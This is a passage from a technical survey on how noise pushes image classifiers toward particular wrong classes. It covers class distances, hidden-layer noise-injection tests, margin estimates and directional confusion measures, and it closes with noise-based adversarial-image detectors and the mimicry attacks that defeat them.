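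A picture can therefore cross a decision boundary while most of its neighbors still belong to its original class. Distances between pictures show where the data lie, but the boundaries also depend on the class weight vectors and biases.

### Scaling distance by spread

The distance between class means ignores how widely each class is scattered. A common correction is the Mahalanobis distance. If μ_i and μ_j are the class means and Σ is the covariance of activations within a class, the distance is

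√((μ_i − μ_j)·Σ⁻¹(μ_i − μ_j)).

This equals the ordinary distance after rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. It assumes that one covariance describes all classes reasonably well.

Suppose class A has its mean at the origin, B has its mean 4 units away along x, and C has its mean 6 units away along y. Within each class, activations have standard deviation 1 along x and 3 along y. B is closer to A in plain distance. After dividing each distance by the standard deviation along that axis, B is 4/1 = 4 away and C is 6/3 = 2 away, so C is closer.

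Which of them is the better prediction depends on the disturbance. The table gives the chance of crossing each boundary when the boundaries lie halfway to each rival, at x = 2 and y = 3.

| Inputs of class A | Crosses toward B | Crosses toward C |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, no added noise | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| An input at the class mean, isotropic noise of 1 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| All inputs, isotropic noise of 1 | 7.9% | 17.1% |

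The scaled distance correctly predicts that clean inputs of A are most often mistaken for C. The plain distance correctly predicts which class isotropic noise pushes an input at the class mean toward. With noise added to the whole class, C still receives more errors, but the network already made most of these on clean inputs. The noise raises the share of inputs mistaken for B by 5.6 percentage points and the share mistaken for C by only 1.3. A test of either distance should therefore separate new errors from existing ones.

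### Comparing class weight vectors

Another approach ignores the data and compares the class weight vectors. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, measure the similarity between two classes by the cosine

w_i·w_j / (‖w_i‖‖w_j‖).

They calculated the cosine for every pair of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in four networks. For a given pair, the variance between networks averaged about 0.0006, or a standard deviation of about 0.02. The networks agree closely, although they would also do so if most pairs had cosines near zero in every network.

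Using the cosine assumes that weight vectors have similar lengths, that biases hardly matter, and that inputs lie close to their own class's direction. The cosine also seems to suit some attacks better than others. Mopuri and colleagues give an example in which DeepFool changed "mixing bowl" to "eggnog", a drink usually pictured in a bowl-like container. They saw such look-alike labels less often with universal perturbations, which fits the earlier finding that one pattern can send many kinds of picture to the same class.

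*The Odds are Odd* (2019) found that attacks move the last-layer features much farther than random noise does along the difference between the weight vectors of the adversarial class and the true class. This is largely expected, because only movement in this direction changes the gap between the two logits. The result supports measuring distance to a boundary along this direction, but it doesn't identify the target in advance.

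The boundary formula from the first section combines the weights with the data. Applied at the mean of class i, it gives

d(i→j) = ((w_i − w_j)·μ_i + b_i − b_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

This accounts for the actual boundary and needs only the class mean and the last layer. It assumes that inputs lie near their class mean. If the noise has a known, uneven covariance, the crossing formula from the section on random noise gives better predictions.

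In a network close to complete neural collapse, all rivals nearly tie on these measures, and such small differences may not be worth ranking.

### Counting neighbors

Neighbor shares use the individual pictures in a class rather than a single class mean. For each picture of class i, we count how many of its nearest neighbors belong to each rival class, then average these counts over the class. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the closest point outside the class belongs to a second class for three of the four points in one class, so the second class is the predicted target.

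This can capture a class with several separate clusters, such as front and side views of cars. It assumes that decision boundaries follow the data, but the neighbors of attacked pictures show that they don't always. Larger classes also supply more neighbors, so the classes should be equally represented.

Branchaud-Charron, Achkar and Jodoin (2019), in *Spectral Metric for Dataset Complexity Assessment*, estimate how much classes i and j overlap by sampling pictures from class i and using nearby pictures to estimate how dense class j is at those points. When they swapped pictures among more and more MNIST classes, their overall measure of overlap rose from 0.12 to 5.51, and the error rate of an AlexNet classifier rose from 1% to 91%.

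That is good evidence that the measure tracks how hard a dataset is, but it doesn't test which classes receive the errors. They also calculated overlap from raw pixels, t-SNE maps and the features of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. To find a particular classifier's weaknesses, the same calculation would have to use its hidden activations.

### Errors that go mostly one way

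A symmetric distance between classes i and j gives the same score to mistaking i for j as to mistaking j for i, even if one error is much more common. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a network labeled 104 shirts as T-shirts but only 62 T-shirts as shirts. In *Few-Shot Learning of a Graph-Based Neural Network Model Without Backpropagation* (2025), a model labeled 152 handwritten 2s as 3s but only 28 handwritten 3s as 2s. That model classifies digits by matching graphs of their shapes, so it is less relevant to ordinary networks.

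Averaging the errors in both directions hides any difference between them. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (2026) ranks pairs of letters by the average of their two error rates. With equal class sizes, a pair with 152 errors in one direction and 28 in the other would get the same score as a pair with 90 in each direction. This is reasonable for the paper's aim of finding pairs that need more separation, but not for predicting targets.

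A symmetric distance can still predict that noise pushes class i mostly toward j but j mostly toward a third class k, because j may be closer to k than to i. But it can't predict that i→j errors are more frequent than j→i errors.

Unequal spread is one cause of such errors. Suppose two class means are 6 units apart, with a boundary halfway between them. If one class has standard deviation 3 and the other 1, the network mislabels 15.9% of the wide class and 0.1% of the narrow one. The distance between the means is the same in both directions, but dividing it by the source class's standard deviation gives 2 for the wide class and 6 for the narrow one.

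| Measure | Main assumption | Can differ by direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between class means | Spread doesn't matter | No |
| Mahalanobis distance with one shared covariance | All classes have the same spread | No |
| Distance between means divided by the source's spread | Inputs scatter evenly around their mean | Yes |
| Cosine between class weight vectors | Weight lengths and biases are similar | No |
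| Distance from the source's mean to the boundary | Inputs lie near their class mean | Yes |
| Hopping distance or neighbor shares | Boundaries follow the data | Yes |

Branchaud-Charron and colleagues use neighbors to estimate the overlap between each pair of classes. Their estimate from class A to class B can differ from the one from B to A, although the exact overlap is symmetric. They then compare each class's whole pattern of overlaps with every other class's, which produces a symmetric matrix and discards any difference between the two directions.

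Targeted attacks also give a directional measure of distance, but they take more computation. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) measures the distance from one digit to another by the size of a targeted attack from the first to the second. Averaging over many pictures took too much computation for extensive experiments, so the paper also used estimated representatives of each class, which gave a comparable pattern of distances.

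### Clusters that merge under noise

Noise may also change which classes are close together. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) study this by tracking clusters of activations. They start with every picture as its own cluster and connect any two pictures whose activations are within a threshold distance. As the threshold rises, clusters merge until only one is left. They use persistent homology, which tracks how shapes change across scales, but here it gives essentially the same result as single-linkage clustering, a standard technique.

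The main experiment used a vision transformer and 200 CIFAR10 pictures, 20 from each class. Gaussian noise lowered the model's accuracy from 96.0% to 91.5% and made clusters from different classes merge at lower thresholds. Setting 10% of pixels to black or white lowered accuracy to 62.0%, and most classes merged at much lower thresholds.

In Athreya and Rosen's two-dimensional plots of the activations, some classes begin to overlap under Gaussian noise, such as cat with dog and automobile with truck. They don't give the noise level at which each pair merges or compare the merging pairs with the network's wrong labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether merging predicts the targets.

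An appendix also reports how noise affects clusters of pictures. Under the strongest Gaussian noise in a standard set of corrupted pictures, the number of clusters at an intermediate threshold rose from 33 to 128, and the share of a class that stayed in its largest cluster fell from 87% to 37%. About 95% of pictures were still in clusters where their own class was the most common, so Athreya and Rosen conclude that classes break into smaller clusters but don't mix with each other.

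The high share is weak evidence against mixing. With 128 clusters for 200 pictures, the average cluster holds fewer than two pictures, and a cluster of one always counts as pure. Both descriptions could also be true at different thresholds. A class might break into fragments, some of which then join another class before they rejoin their own.

The merging process also limits what this method could predict. One pair of nearby pictures is enough to join two large clusters, so an early merge may reflect a few unusual pictures. If cats and dogs merge first and deer join them later, deer have the same merge threshold with both, even if they are closer to one of them. Merging is symmetric, so it can't show whether noise makes the classifier mistake cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats.

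The appendix also contains a possible sign of a common target. Changing scattered pixels to black or white reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 10.0%, and so did noise that imitates random variation in the number of photons a camera records. A network that gives every picture the same label would score exactly 10% on ten equally common classes. Random guessing would also average 10%, so telling the two apart would require the predicted labels.

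Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, keep both the labels and the direction of errors, but measure errors instead of predicting them from distances. They train a linear classifier on the activations of each hidden layer and draw an arrow from each true class to each wrong label, weighted by how often that error occurs. Adding up the weights of the arrows into a class shows how often the other classes are mistaken for it.

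Early in training, a few classes attracted many of the errors. Which classes these were depended partly on the order of the training data, not only on the initial weights. Later, errors occurred mostly within groups of related classes, such as animals or trees. These results come from clean pictures. To find out whether the nearest classes also attract the errors that noise adds, one could compare the arrows with class distances at the same layer, then repeat the measurement with noise.

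## Testing a network by injecting noise at a hidden layer

The distances between classes predict which wrong labels noise will produce, and an experimenter can test that prediction by adding noise to a hidden layer and counting how often each wrong label appears. The test takes little compute because only the layers after the noise have to run again for each noisy copy of the activations.

### The basic procedure

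1. Choose a hidden layer and record its activations for a few hundred inputs of each class. Keep only inputs that the network labels correctly, so that existing errors don't mix with new ones.
2. Choose the covariance matrix S, which sets how strong the noise is in each direction.
3. Add a random draw of noise to each activation, run the remaining layers and record the label. Repeat this about 50 times per input.
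4. Make a table with a row for each true class and a column for each assigned label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at several strengths, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the typical activation length. Keep a separate table for each strength, because the preferred target can change as the noise grows.

When noise is injected at the last hidden layer, only the class weight vectors and biases come after it. The crossing formula then predicts how often each rival overtakes the original class, so a large mismatch between the predicted and measured rates points to a bug in the experiment. Noise injected at an earlier layer also passes through the layers in between. If a target appears only when the noise is injected early, those layers are probably responsible.

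There are three natural choices for S:

- Isotropic noise treats all directions alike, including directions in which real activations never vary.
- Noise with the covariance of clean activations within a class mostly stays in directions where real inputs differ.
- Noise that imitates a bad camera requires a measurement first. The experimenter adds noise to the pixels, records the resulting shifts in h, and uses the mean and covariance of those shifts.

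For a fair comparison, all three should have the same average squared length, which for noise with mean zero is the sum of the diagonal entries of S.

### What the counts can prove

Suppose each of ten classes contributes 100 errors. Any one class can receive only the 900 errors from the other nine, so an even spread gives it 900/9 = 100. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of this count is √(900 × 1/9 × 8/9), or about 9.4. A class that receives 240 errors is then about 15 standard deviations above an even spread.

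However, repeated draws on one input aren't independent, because they all start from the same activation and tend to cross the same nearby boundary. Fifty "dog" errors from one unusual cat picture provide little more evidence about cats in general than a single error does. If each input supplies m errors, and ρ is the correlation between whether two errors from the same input land in the class, the standard deviation is √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent.

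| Errors per input | Correlation ρ | Standard deviation | How far 240 is above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 9.4 | 14.8 standard deviations |
| 10 | 0.5 | 22.1 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 29.8 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 94.3 | 1.5 |

In the last row, each class's 100 errors all come from a single input, so the 900 errors are effectively nine observations, and a count of 240 is not unusual.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) had a similar problem in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, because many of their networks classified the same pictures. The standard error of one estimate was 0.117 when they treated the results as independent, but 0.297 when they grouped results that shared pictures.

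The simplest remedy is to resample by input. Each repetition draws as many inputs from each true class as the original sample had, allowing repeats, and keeps all the noisy copies of each input drawn. It then rebuilds the table and records each class's share of the errors. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of a class's shares gives its confidence interval. One of the ten classes always has the highest count, even by chance, so it's safer to use half of the inputs to pick the suspect class and the rest to test it.

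The individual rows are also needed to tell whether the class is a common target or mainly a target for a few source classes, because both patterns can produce a total of 240. The class might receive about 27 errors from each of the other nine classes, or 100 from each of two classes and 40 from the other seven combined.

### Pushing toward each rival

Random noise rarely explores any one direction very far. A more direct test moves every activation of class i along w_j − w_i in small steps, and records the length at which half of the inputs have changed label. Here is a made-up result for pictures of cats at a layer with 512 dimensions:

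| Push | Length at which half the labels have changed | Most common new label |
|---|---|---|
| Toward dog | 2.1 | Dog |
| Toward deer | 3.4 | Dog |
| Toward truck | 5.0 | Truck |
| Random directions | Not reached at 40 | Frog |

The push toward "deer" changes the label to "dog" because the two class directions overlap, so the experimenter should record the new label as well as the length of the push.

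The difference between the class means can replace w_j − w_i as the direction of the push. At the last hidden layer, a push in this direction must be at least as long to reach the boundary between i and j, because w_j − w_i gives the shortest route. If the two directions are 60° apart, it must be twice as long. At earlier layers, w_j − w_i generally has a different number of entries from the layer's activations, so the difference between the class means is easier to use.

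Random pushes of equal length serve as a control, but a chosen direction can outperform them without pointing to a preferred target. In 512 dimensions, a typical random push has to be about √512, or 23, times as long as the shortest push that crosses the boundary, and half of all random pushes move away from the boundary. Any direction with some connection to a class will do better than that, so it is more useful to compare directions toward rival classes with each other. Random pushes do show which label the network gives to badly disturbed activations, and in the made-up table "frog" looks like a default of this kind.

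### Margins at a hidden layer

An experimenter can also estimate the distance to the decision boundary with each rival class without perturbing the activations. Dividing the difference between the two class scores by the length of its gradient with respect to the layer's activations gives a first-order estimate of this distance. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) distinguishes such hidden margins from input margins, which are distances to a decision boundary in the input space, and output margins, which are differences between class scores. The margins in the earlier sections are output margins.

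*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) uses this estimate during training. It sets a desired distance γ and, at several hidden layers, adds a penalty of max{0, γ − d} for an example at distance d from the boundary, where d is negative on the wrong side. With γ = 2, an example 1.5 units inside its own region gets a penalty of 0.5, and one 0.5 units on the wrong side gets a penalty of 2.5.

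*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) applies the same estimate to trained networks and collects the training examples' distances to the decision boundary at each layer into a distribution. Work on margins usually keeps only the distance to the nearest rival class, but finding preferred targets requires a separate distribution for each pair of source and rival. The low end of each distribution matters most, because weak noise mainly affects the inputs closest to a boundary. A rival with a typical distance of 6 can receive more errors than one with a typical distance of 5 if a tenth of the inputs lie within 1 unit of the first rival's boundary.

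The margin at a hidden layer, meaning the distance from an activation to a decision boundary, depends on an arbitrary scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but makes the activations and margins at the first of these layers ten times as large. The ranking of wrong classes by margin at that layer stays the same. Comparing margins between layers or networks requires a common unit, such as the typical spread of the activations.

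Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, searched for boundary points in the input space instead. For each picture and each rival class, they looked for the nearest point where the two classes' outputs differed by at most 0.001. This took millions of searches on 240 processor cores. They chose this method partly because earlier work had found that the first-order estimate is probably well below the true distance. That underestimate could change the ranking of rival classes only if its size varies between them.

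In their main experiment, they trained networks on data in which 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. The mislabeled examples ended up much closer to a boundary than the correctly labeled ones. So if a test uses training pictures, a few mislabeled ones could account for many of the errors under weak noise. It's worth looking at the first pictures whose predicted label changes.

### Where noise moves a class mean

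Noise that averages zero at one layer can have a nonzero average effect at a later one. *The Neuromorphic Supremacy* (Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect as "cluster shift", the distance each class mean moves from its clean position as the noise increases. The paper uses cluster shift, along with the size and separation of the class clusters, to compare how stable different networks are on noisy digits.

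To tell which rival class benefits from a drift, we need its projection onto the direction of each rival, not just its length. Let μ be the drift of class i's mean at the last hidden layer, and let n = w_j − w_i. Then n·μ is the average change in j's logit relative to i's. Dividing this by class i's average margin over j gives the fraction of that margin the drift removes.

Suppose that μ = (3, 4), and that class A has three rivals:

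| Rival | n | Average margin | Distance before | n·μ | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 0) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| C | (0, −1) | 3 | 3 | −4 | 7 |
| D | (0, 2) | 10 | 5 | 8 | 1 |

C is the nearest rival for clean inputs, but the drift moves the class away from C and removes 80% of the margin over D. With moderate noise around the shifted mean, D should receive the most errors. The spread of the noise still matters, so the full prediction requires using the reduced margin m − n·μ in the crossing formula.

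An experimenter can repeat this calculation at each noise strength. If one rival's n·μ grows steadily with noise strength for nearly every source class, noise is likely pushing inputs from many classes toward that rival.

### Measuring one-way confusion

The completed table also shows whether the network labels class i inputs as j more often than it labels class j inputs as i. Caglar and colleagues define three measures of this asymmetry. They first divide each row by its total, so that C_ij is the share of class i inputs that the network labels as j.

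- Breadth is the share of class pairs in which C_ij and C_ji differ at all.
- Strength is the average size of the difference among those pairs.
- The Frobenius index removes the correct answers from the table and divides the length of C − Cᵀ by the length of C, treating each table as one long vector. It is 0 when every confusion is equally common in both directions and √2, or about 1.41, when every confusion goes only one way.

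Suppose a network labels 30% of cats as dogs and 10% of dogs as cats. It also labels 6% of trucks as dogs but no dogs as trucks, and it labels 2% of cats as trucks and 2% of trucks as cats. Two of the three pairs are uneven, so the breadth is 0.67. The strength is (0.20 + 0.06)/2 = 0.13, and the Frobenius index is 0.91.

Identifying the target from these numbers requires subtracting what each class sends from what it receives. "Dog" receives 0.30 + 0.06 and sends 0.10, for a balance of +0.26, while "cat" has −0.20 and "truck" has −0.06, so "dog" is the target.

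Caglar and colleagues used their measures to compare people with networks on pictures in 16 categories, distorted in twelve ways. The networks confused fewer pairs of categories unevenly (54%, against 71% for people), but their average difference in those pairs was more than three times as large. The three most common wrong answers made up 63% of the networks' errors and 41% of the people's.

The wrong class that each network predicted most often depended on the distortion. Across the test conditions, each network had between 7 and 18 different classes in that position. ResNet-152 often misclassified images as "dog" or "keyboard" under uniform noise, and as "bottle", "chair" or "clock" when a filter removed the coarse structure of the picture. The most common wrong class under one kind of noise may therefore not be the most common under another.

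Caglar and colleagues also tested three networks on ImageNet with noise, blur and reduced contrast. With 1,000 classes, most cells of the table are empty, so they measured the effective number of wrong classes that each true class's errors were spread over. This number is exp(H), where H is the entropy of those errors. It equals 9 if the errors are spread evenly over nine classes, and about 2.6 if one class takes 70% and three others take 10% each. The effective number was between 4 and 24 per class for the networks, compared with about 46 in simulated tables with diffuse errors and the same number of trials.

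Caglar and colleagues conclude that these errors were not concentrated in a shared group of classes. They took the table's columns for the 50 classes that received the most errors and its rows for 50 classes those errors came from. This block held only about 3.5% of all errors, which is weak evidence because it leaves out 950 of the true classes. If every class made equally many errors and all of them went to the same 50 classes, the block would still hold only about 5%. The total for each column of the full table would be a better test.

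These measures need care when errors are scarce. Breadth rises with the number of trials, because two measured rates are rarely exactly equal. Caglar and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that breadth fell to one person's level when they cut the pooled human data to that person's number of trials.

They consider the Frobenius index much less sensitive to empty cells, but chance can inflate it too. If the true rates are symmetric and every wrong-label cell has an average count of λ, the index is about √(2/(1 + λ)). In their comparison of people with modern networks, each class had about 77 trials for a network and 308 for people. At the reported accuracies, vision transformers made roughly 1.5 errors per cell and people 7.8, so chance alone would give indices of about 0.89 and 0.48 if the errors were evenly spread. The reported indices were 1.33 and 0.88, and some of the gap between them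 may therefore come from the different numbers of trials.

For part of their analysis, the researchers also excluded 40 of the 1,650 tables because nearly every answer in them fell into one class. This makes sense for the curves they wanted to fit, but a search for common targets should keep these tables because they contain the clearest examples.

### Checking every noise pattern

Random draws can miss rare errors. For a very small network, a model checker can find them. This program either proves that a rule holds in every allowed case or returns a counterexample. In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) applied one to a network that distinguishes two types of leukemia from the activity of five genes. They started with a wide range of noise, measured in whole percentages of each input value, and narrowed it until the checker found no noise pattern that changed a correct label.

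Noise of up to ±11% did not change the label of any test input that the network had classified correctly. Some inputs kept their label even with 50% noise, while a few near the boundary changed label with much less. The counterexamples also showed which genes mattered. For example, none of them involved an increase in the fifth input.

The network was more likely to misclassify one type of leukemia than the other, and about 70% of the training examples belonged to the more robust type. Naseer and colleagues conclude that the unequal training data biased the network. That is plausible, but one network can't establish the cause. They also didn't try to list every counterexample, so the number found for each class depends partly on how the checker searched. Equal class sizes don't always solve the problem, since networks retrained on equal numbers of both types, after randomly deleting examples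 of the larger one, still misclassified the same type more often under noise. A class with few examples can be fragile because those examples cover its region poorly, and deleting examples of the other class doesn't improve that coverage.

This approach doesn't scale to images. Five inputs with 23 settings each (whole percentages from −11 to +11) have about 6.4 million combinations. For a CIFAR10 picture, which has 3,072 inputs, the number of combinations has more than 4,000 digits. A model checker doesn't have to try them one by one, but the problem still grows very quickly with the number of inputs. The approach also gives a worst-case guarantee, which doesn't show how often random noise would cause an error.

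### Using noise to test a single input

The same idea can help detect whether someone has tampered with a particular picture. *The Odds are Odd* finds that noise often partly undoes an attack, and proposes a test based on this. If an attack has made the network classify a cat as a dog, adding noise tends to raise the cat logit relative to the dog logit.

For a picture with the label i, the test has four steps:

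1. Add many draws of noise to the picture, and average the change in z_j − z_i for each rival j.
2. Subtract the average change for clean pictures of class i, and divide by the standard deviation of that change. Both numbers come from training data, separately for each pair of classes.
3. Flag the picture if the score for any rival exceeds a threshold, which is set so that only about 1% of clean pictures raise an alarm.
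4. Take the rival that exceeds its threshold by the most as the likely original class.

The second step matters because noise also shifts the network's outputs on clean pictures. Suppose noise raises "cat" by 3 and "truck" by 1.5 on a suspicious picture of a dog. If noise usually raises both by 1 on clean dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the scores are 4 and 1, so only the shift toward "cat" is unusual. A large average shift on clean pictures for one pair of classes also shows that noise tends to push pictures of the first class toward the second.

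On CIFAR10, attacked pictures were farther from the nearest boundary than clean ones, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so closeness to a boundary doesn't seem to explain how they respond to noise. The paper suggests that an attacked picture sits in a narrow cone of the wrong class, surrounded by the true class. Noise then tends to move it toward the true class. In these tests, though, the true class usually didn't become the most likely label again, so the label of a noisy copy isn't enough to correct the error.

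The test detected 93.8% to 99.1% of pictures altered by ordinary PGD attacks on three CIFAR10 networks, with false alarms on 0.2% to 1.4% of clean pictures. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6%, with false alarms on at most 1.9%. But if only one picture in a thousand is an attack, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of clean pictures raises about ten false alarms for every attack it detects.

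The paper also reports results for an attacker who knows about the test and computes the perturbation on many noisy copies at once. The detection rate on the CIFAR10 networks fell to between 71.4% and 81.3%, with 2.8% to 4.5% false alarms.

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) designed a stronger attack. For each class, they calculated the average logits of clean pictures with that label, before and after adding noise. They adjusted the attacked picture until its logits with and without noise matched the corresponding averages for the target class. The table shows the share of attacked pictures that the test detected on a CIFAR10 network, at a false alarm rate of 1% on clean pictures. Pixel values range from −1 to 1.

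| Noise used by the test | Ordinary attack | Attack computed on noisy copies | Mimicry attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.2% | 29.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 77.6% | 0.0% |

The test was less likely to flag a picture altered by the mimicry attack than a clean one. Even with 5% false alarms allowed, it caught at most 2.2% of the attacked pictures. The simpler attack on noisy copies also nearly defeated the test at a noise level of 0.1, so the earlier result of more than 70% looks optimistic.

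The last row needs a different explanation from the others. With noise of 10, about 92% of the pixel values are clipped to −1 or 1, and almost nothing of the picture survives. The noisy logits must therefore be nearly the same for every picture, so the change under noise mostly reflects the logits before the noise. The test probably detects the ordinary attack because the attack produced unusually extreme logits, not because noise moved the picture back toward its true class.

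Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on mimicry attacks. It caught 62.7% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but an attack aimed at this detector reduced the detection rate to 1.7%. Repeatedly retraining the detector on new attacks raised the rate only to 2.9%. These results are strong evidence against relying on noisy logits to catch an informed attacker. They don't affect the test of a whole network on clean inputs, where no attacker chooses the pictures.

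### How a noise test can mislead

Injected noise can create activations that no picture would produce. A ReLU layer never outputs negative numbers, but adding Gaussian noise to its output makes about half of the zero entries negative. Replacing those negative values with zero raises the average output of an inactive unit from zero to about 0.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Hundreds of inactive units then shift upward together, which can favor whichever class gives them positive weights. Adding the noise just before the ReLU usually produces a smaller shift, because inactive units normally have negative inputs there, and this shift comes from how the network itself processes noise. Comparing the results with a table from noisy pictures shows whether the target also appears under realistic conditions.

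The covariance of the injected noise can determine which wrong class the network prefers. In the three-class example from the section on random noise, stretching the noise in one direction changed the preferred class from B to C. Even with isotropic noise, the result depends on how each unit is scaled. Multiplying one ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged, but injected noise of a fixed size then affects later layers only a tenth as much through that unit. Two networks that label every picture identically can therefore have different preferred targets in this test. Scaling the noise to each unit's normal variation removes this particular problem.

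The choice of layer also matters. Noise injected at the last hidden layer can't reveal whether an earlier layer stretches pixel noise toward one class. Noise injected at an early layer can include disturbances that the layers before it would normally have removed. A target class is more convincing if it appears with noise at several layers and with pixel noise than if it appears with noise at only one layer.

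On an activation plateau, the logits hardly respond to small changes, so dividing the margin by the gradient gives a very large distance even if the class boundary is close. Suppose the margin over a rival class is 4, and it falls by 0.1 per unit of distance for the first unit and by 10 per unit after that. The first-order estimate is 40, but the true distance along that line is about 1.4. Pushing in small steps would find this boundary, as long as the push goes in the right direction.

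Thousands of random noise draws can miss a short, narrow path to a wrong class, because in 512 dimensions a random direction is almost never within 60° of a given one. A class that receives few errors in the noise test may therefore still be an easy target for an attacker. Ruling that out requires a targeted search toward the class, from many inputs and several starting points, in addition to the random draws.
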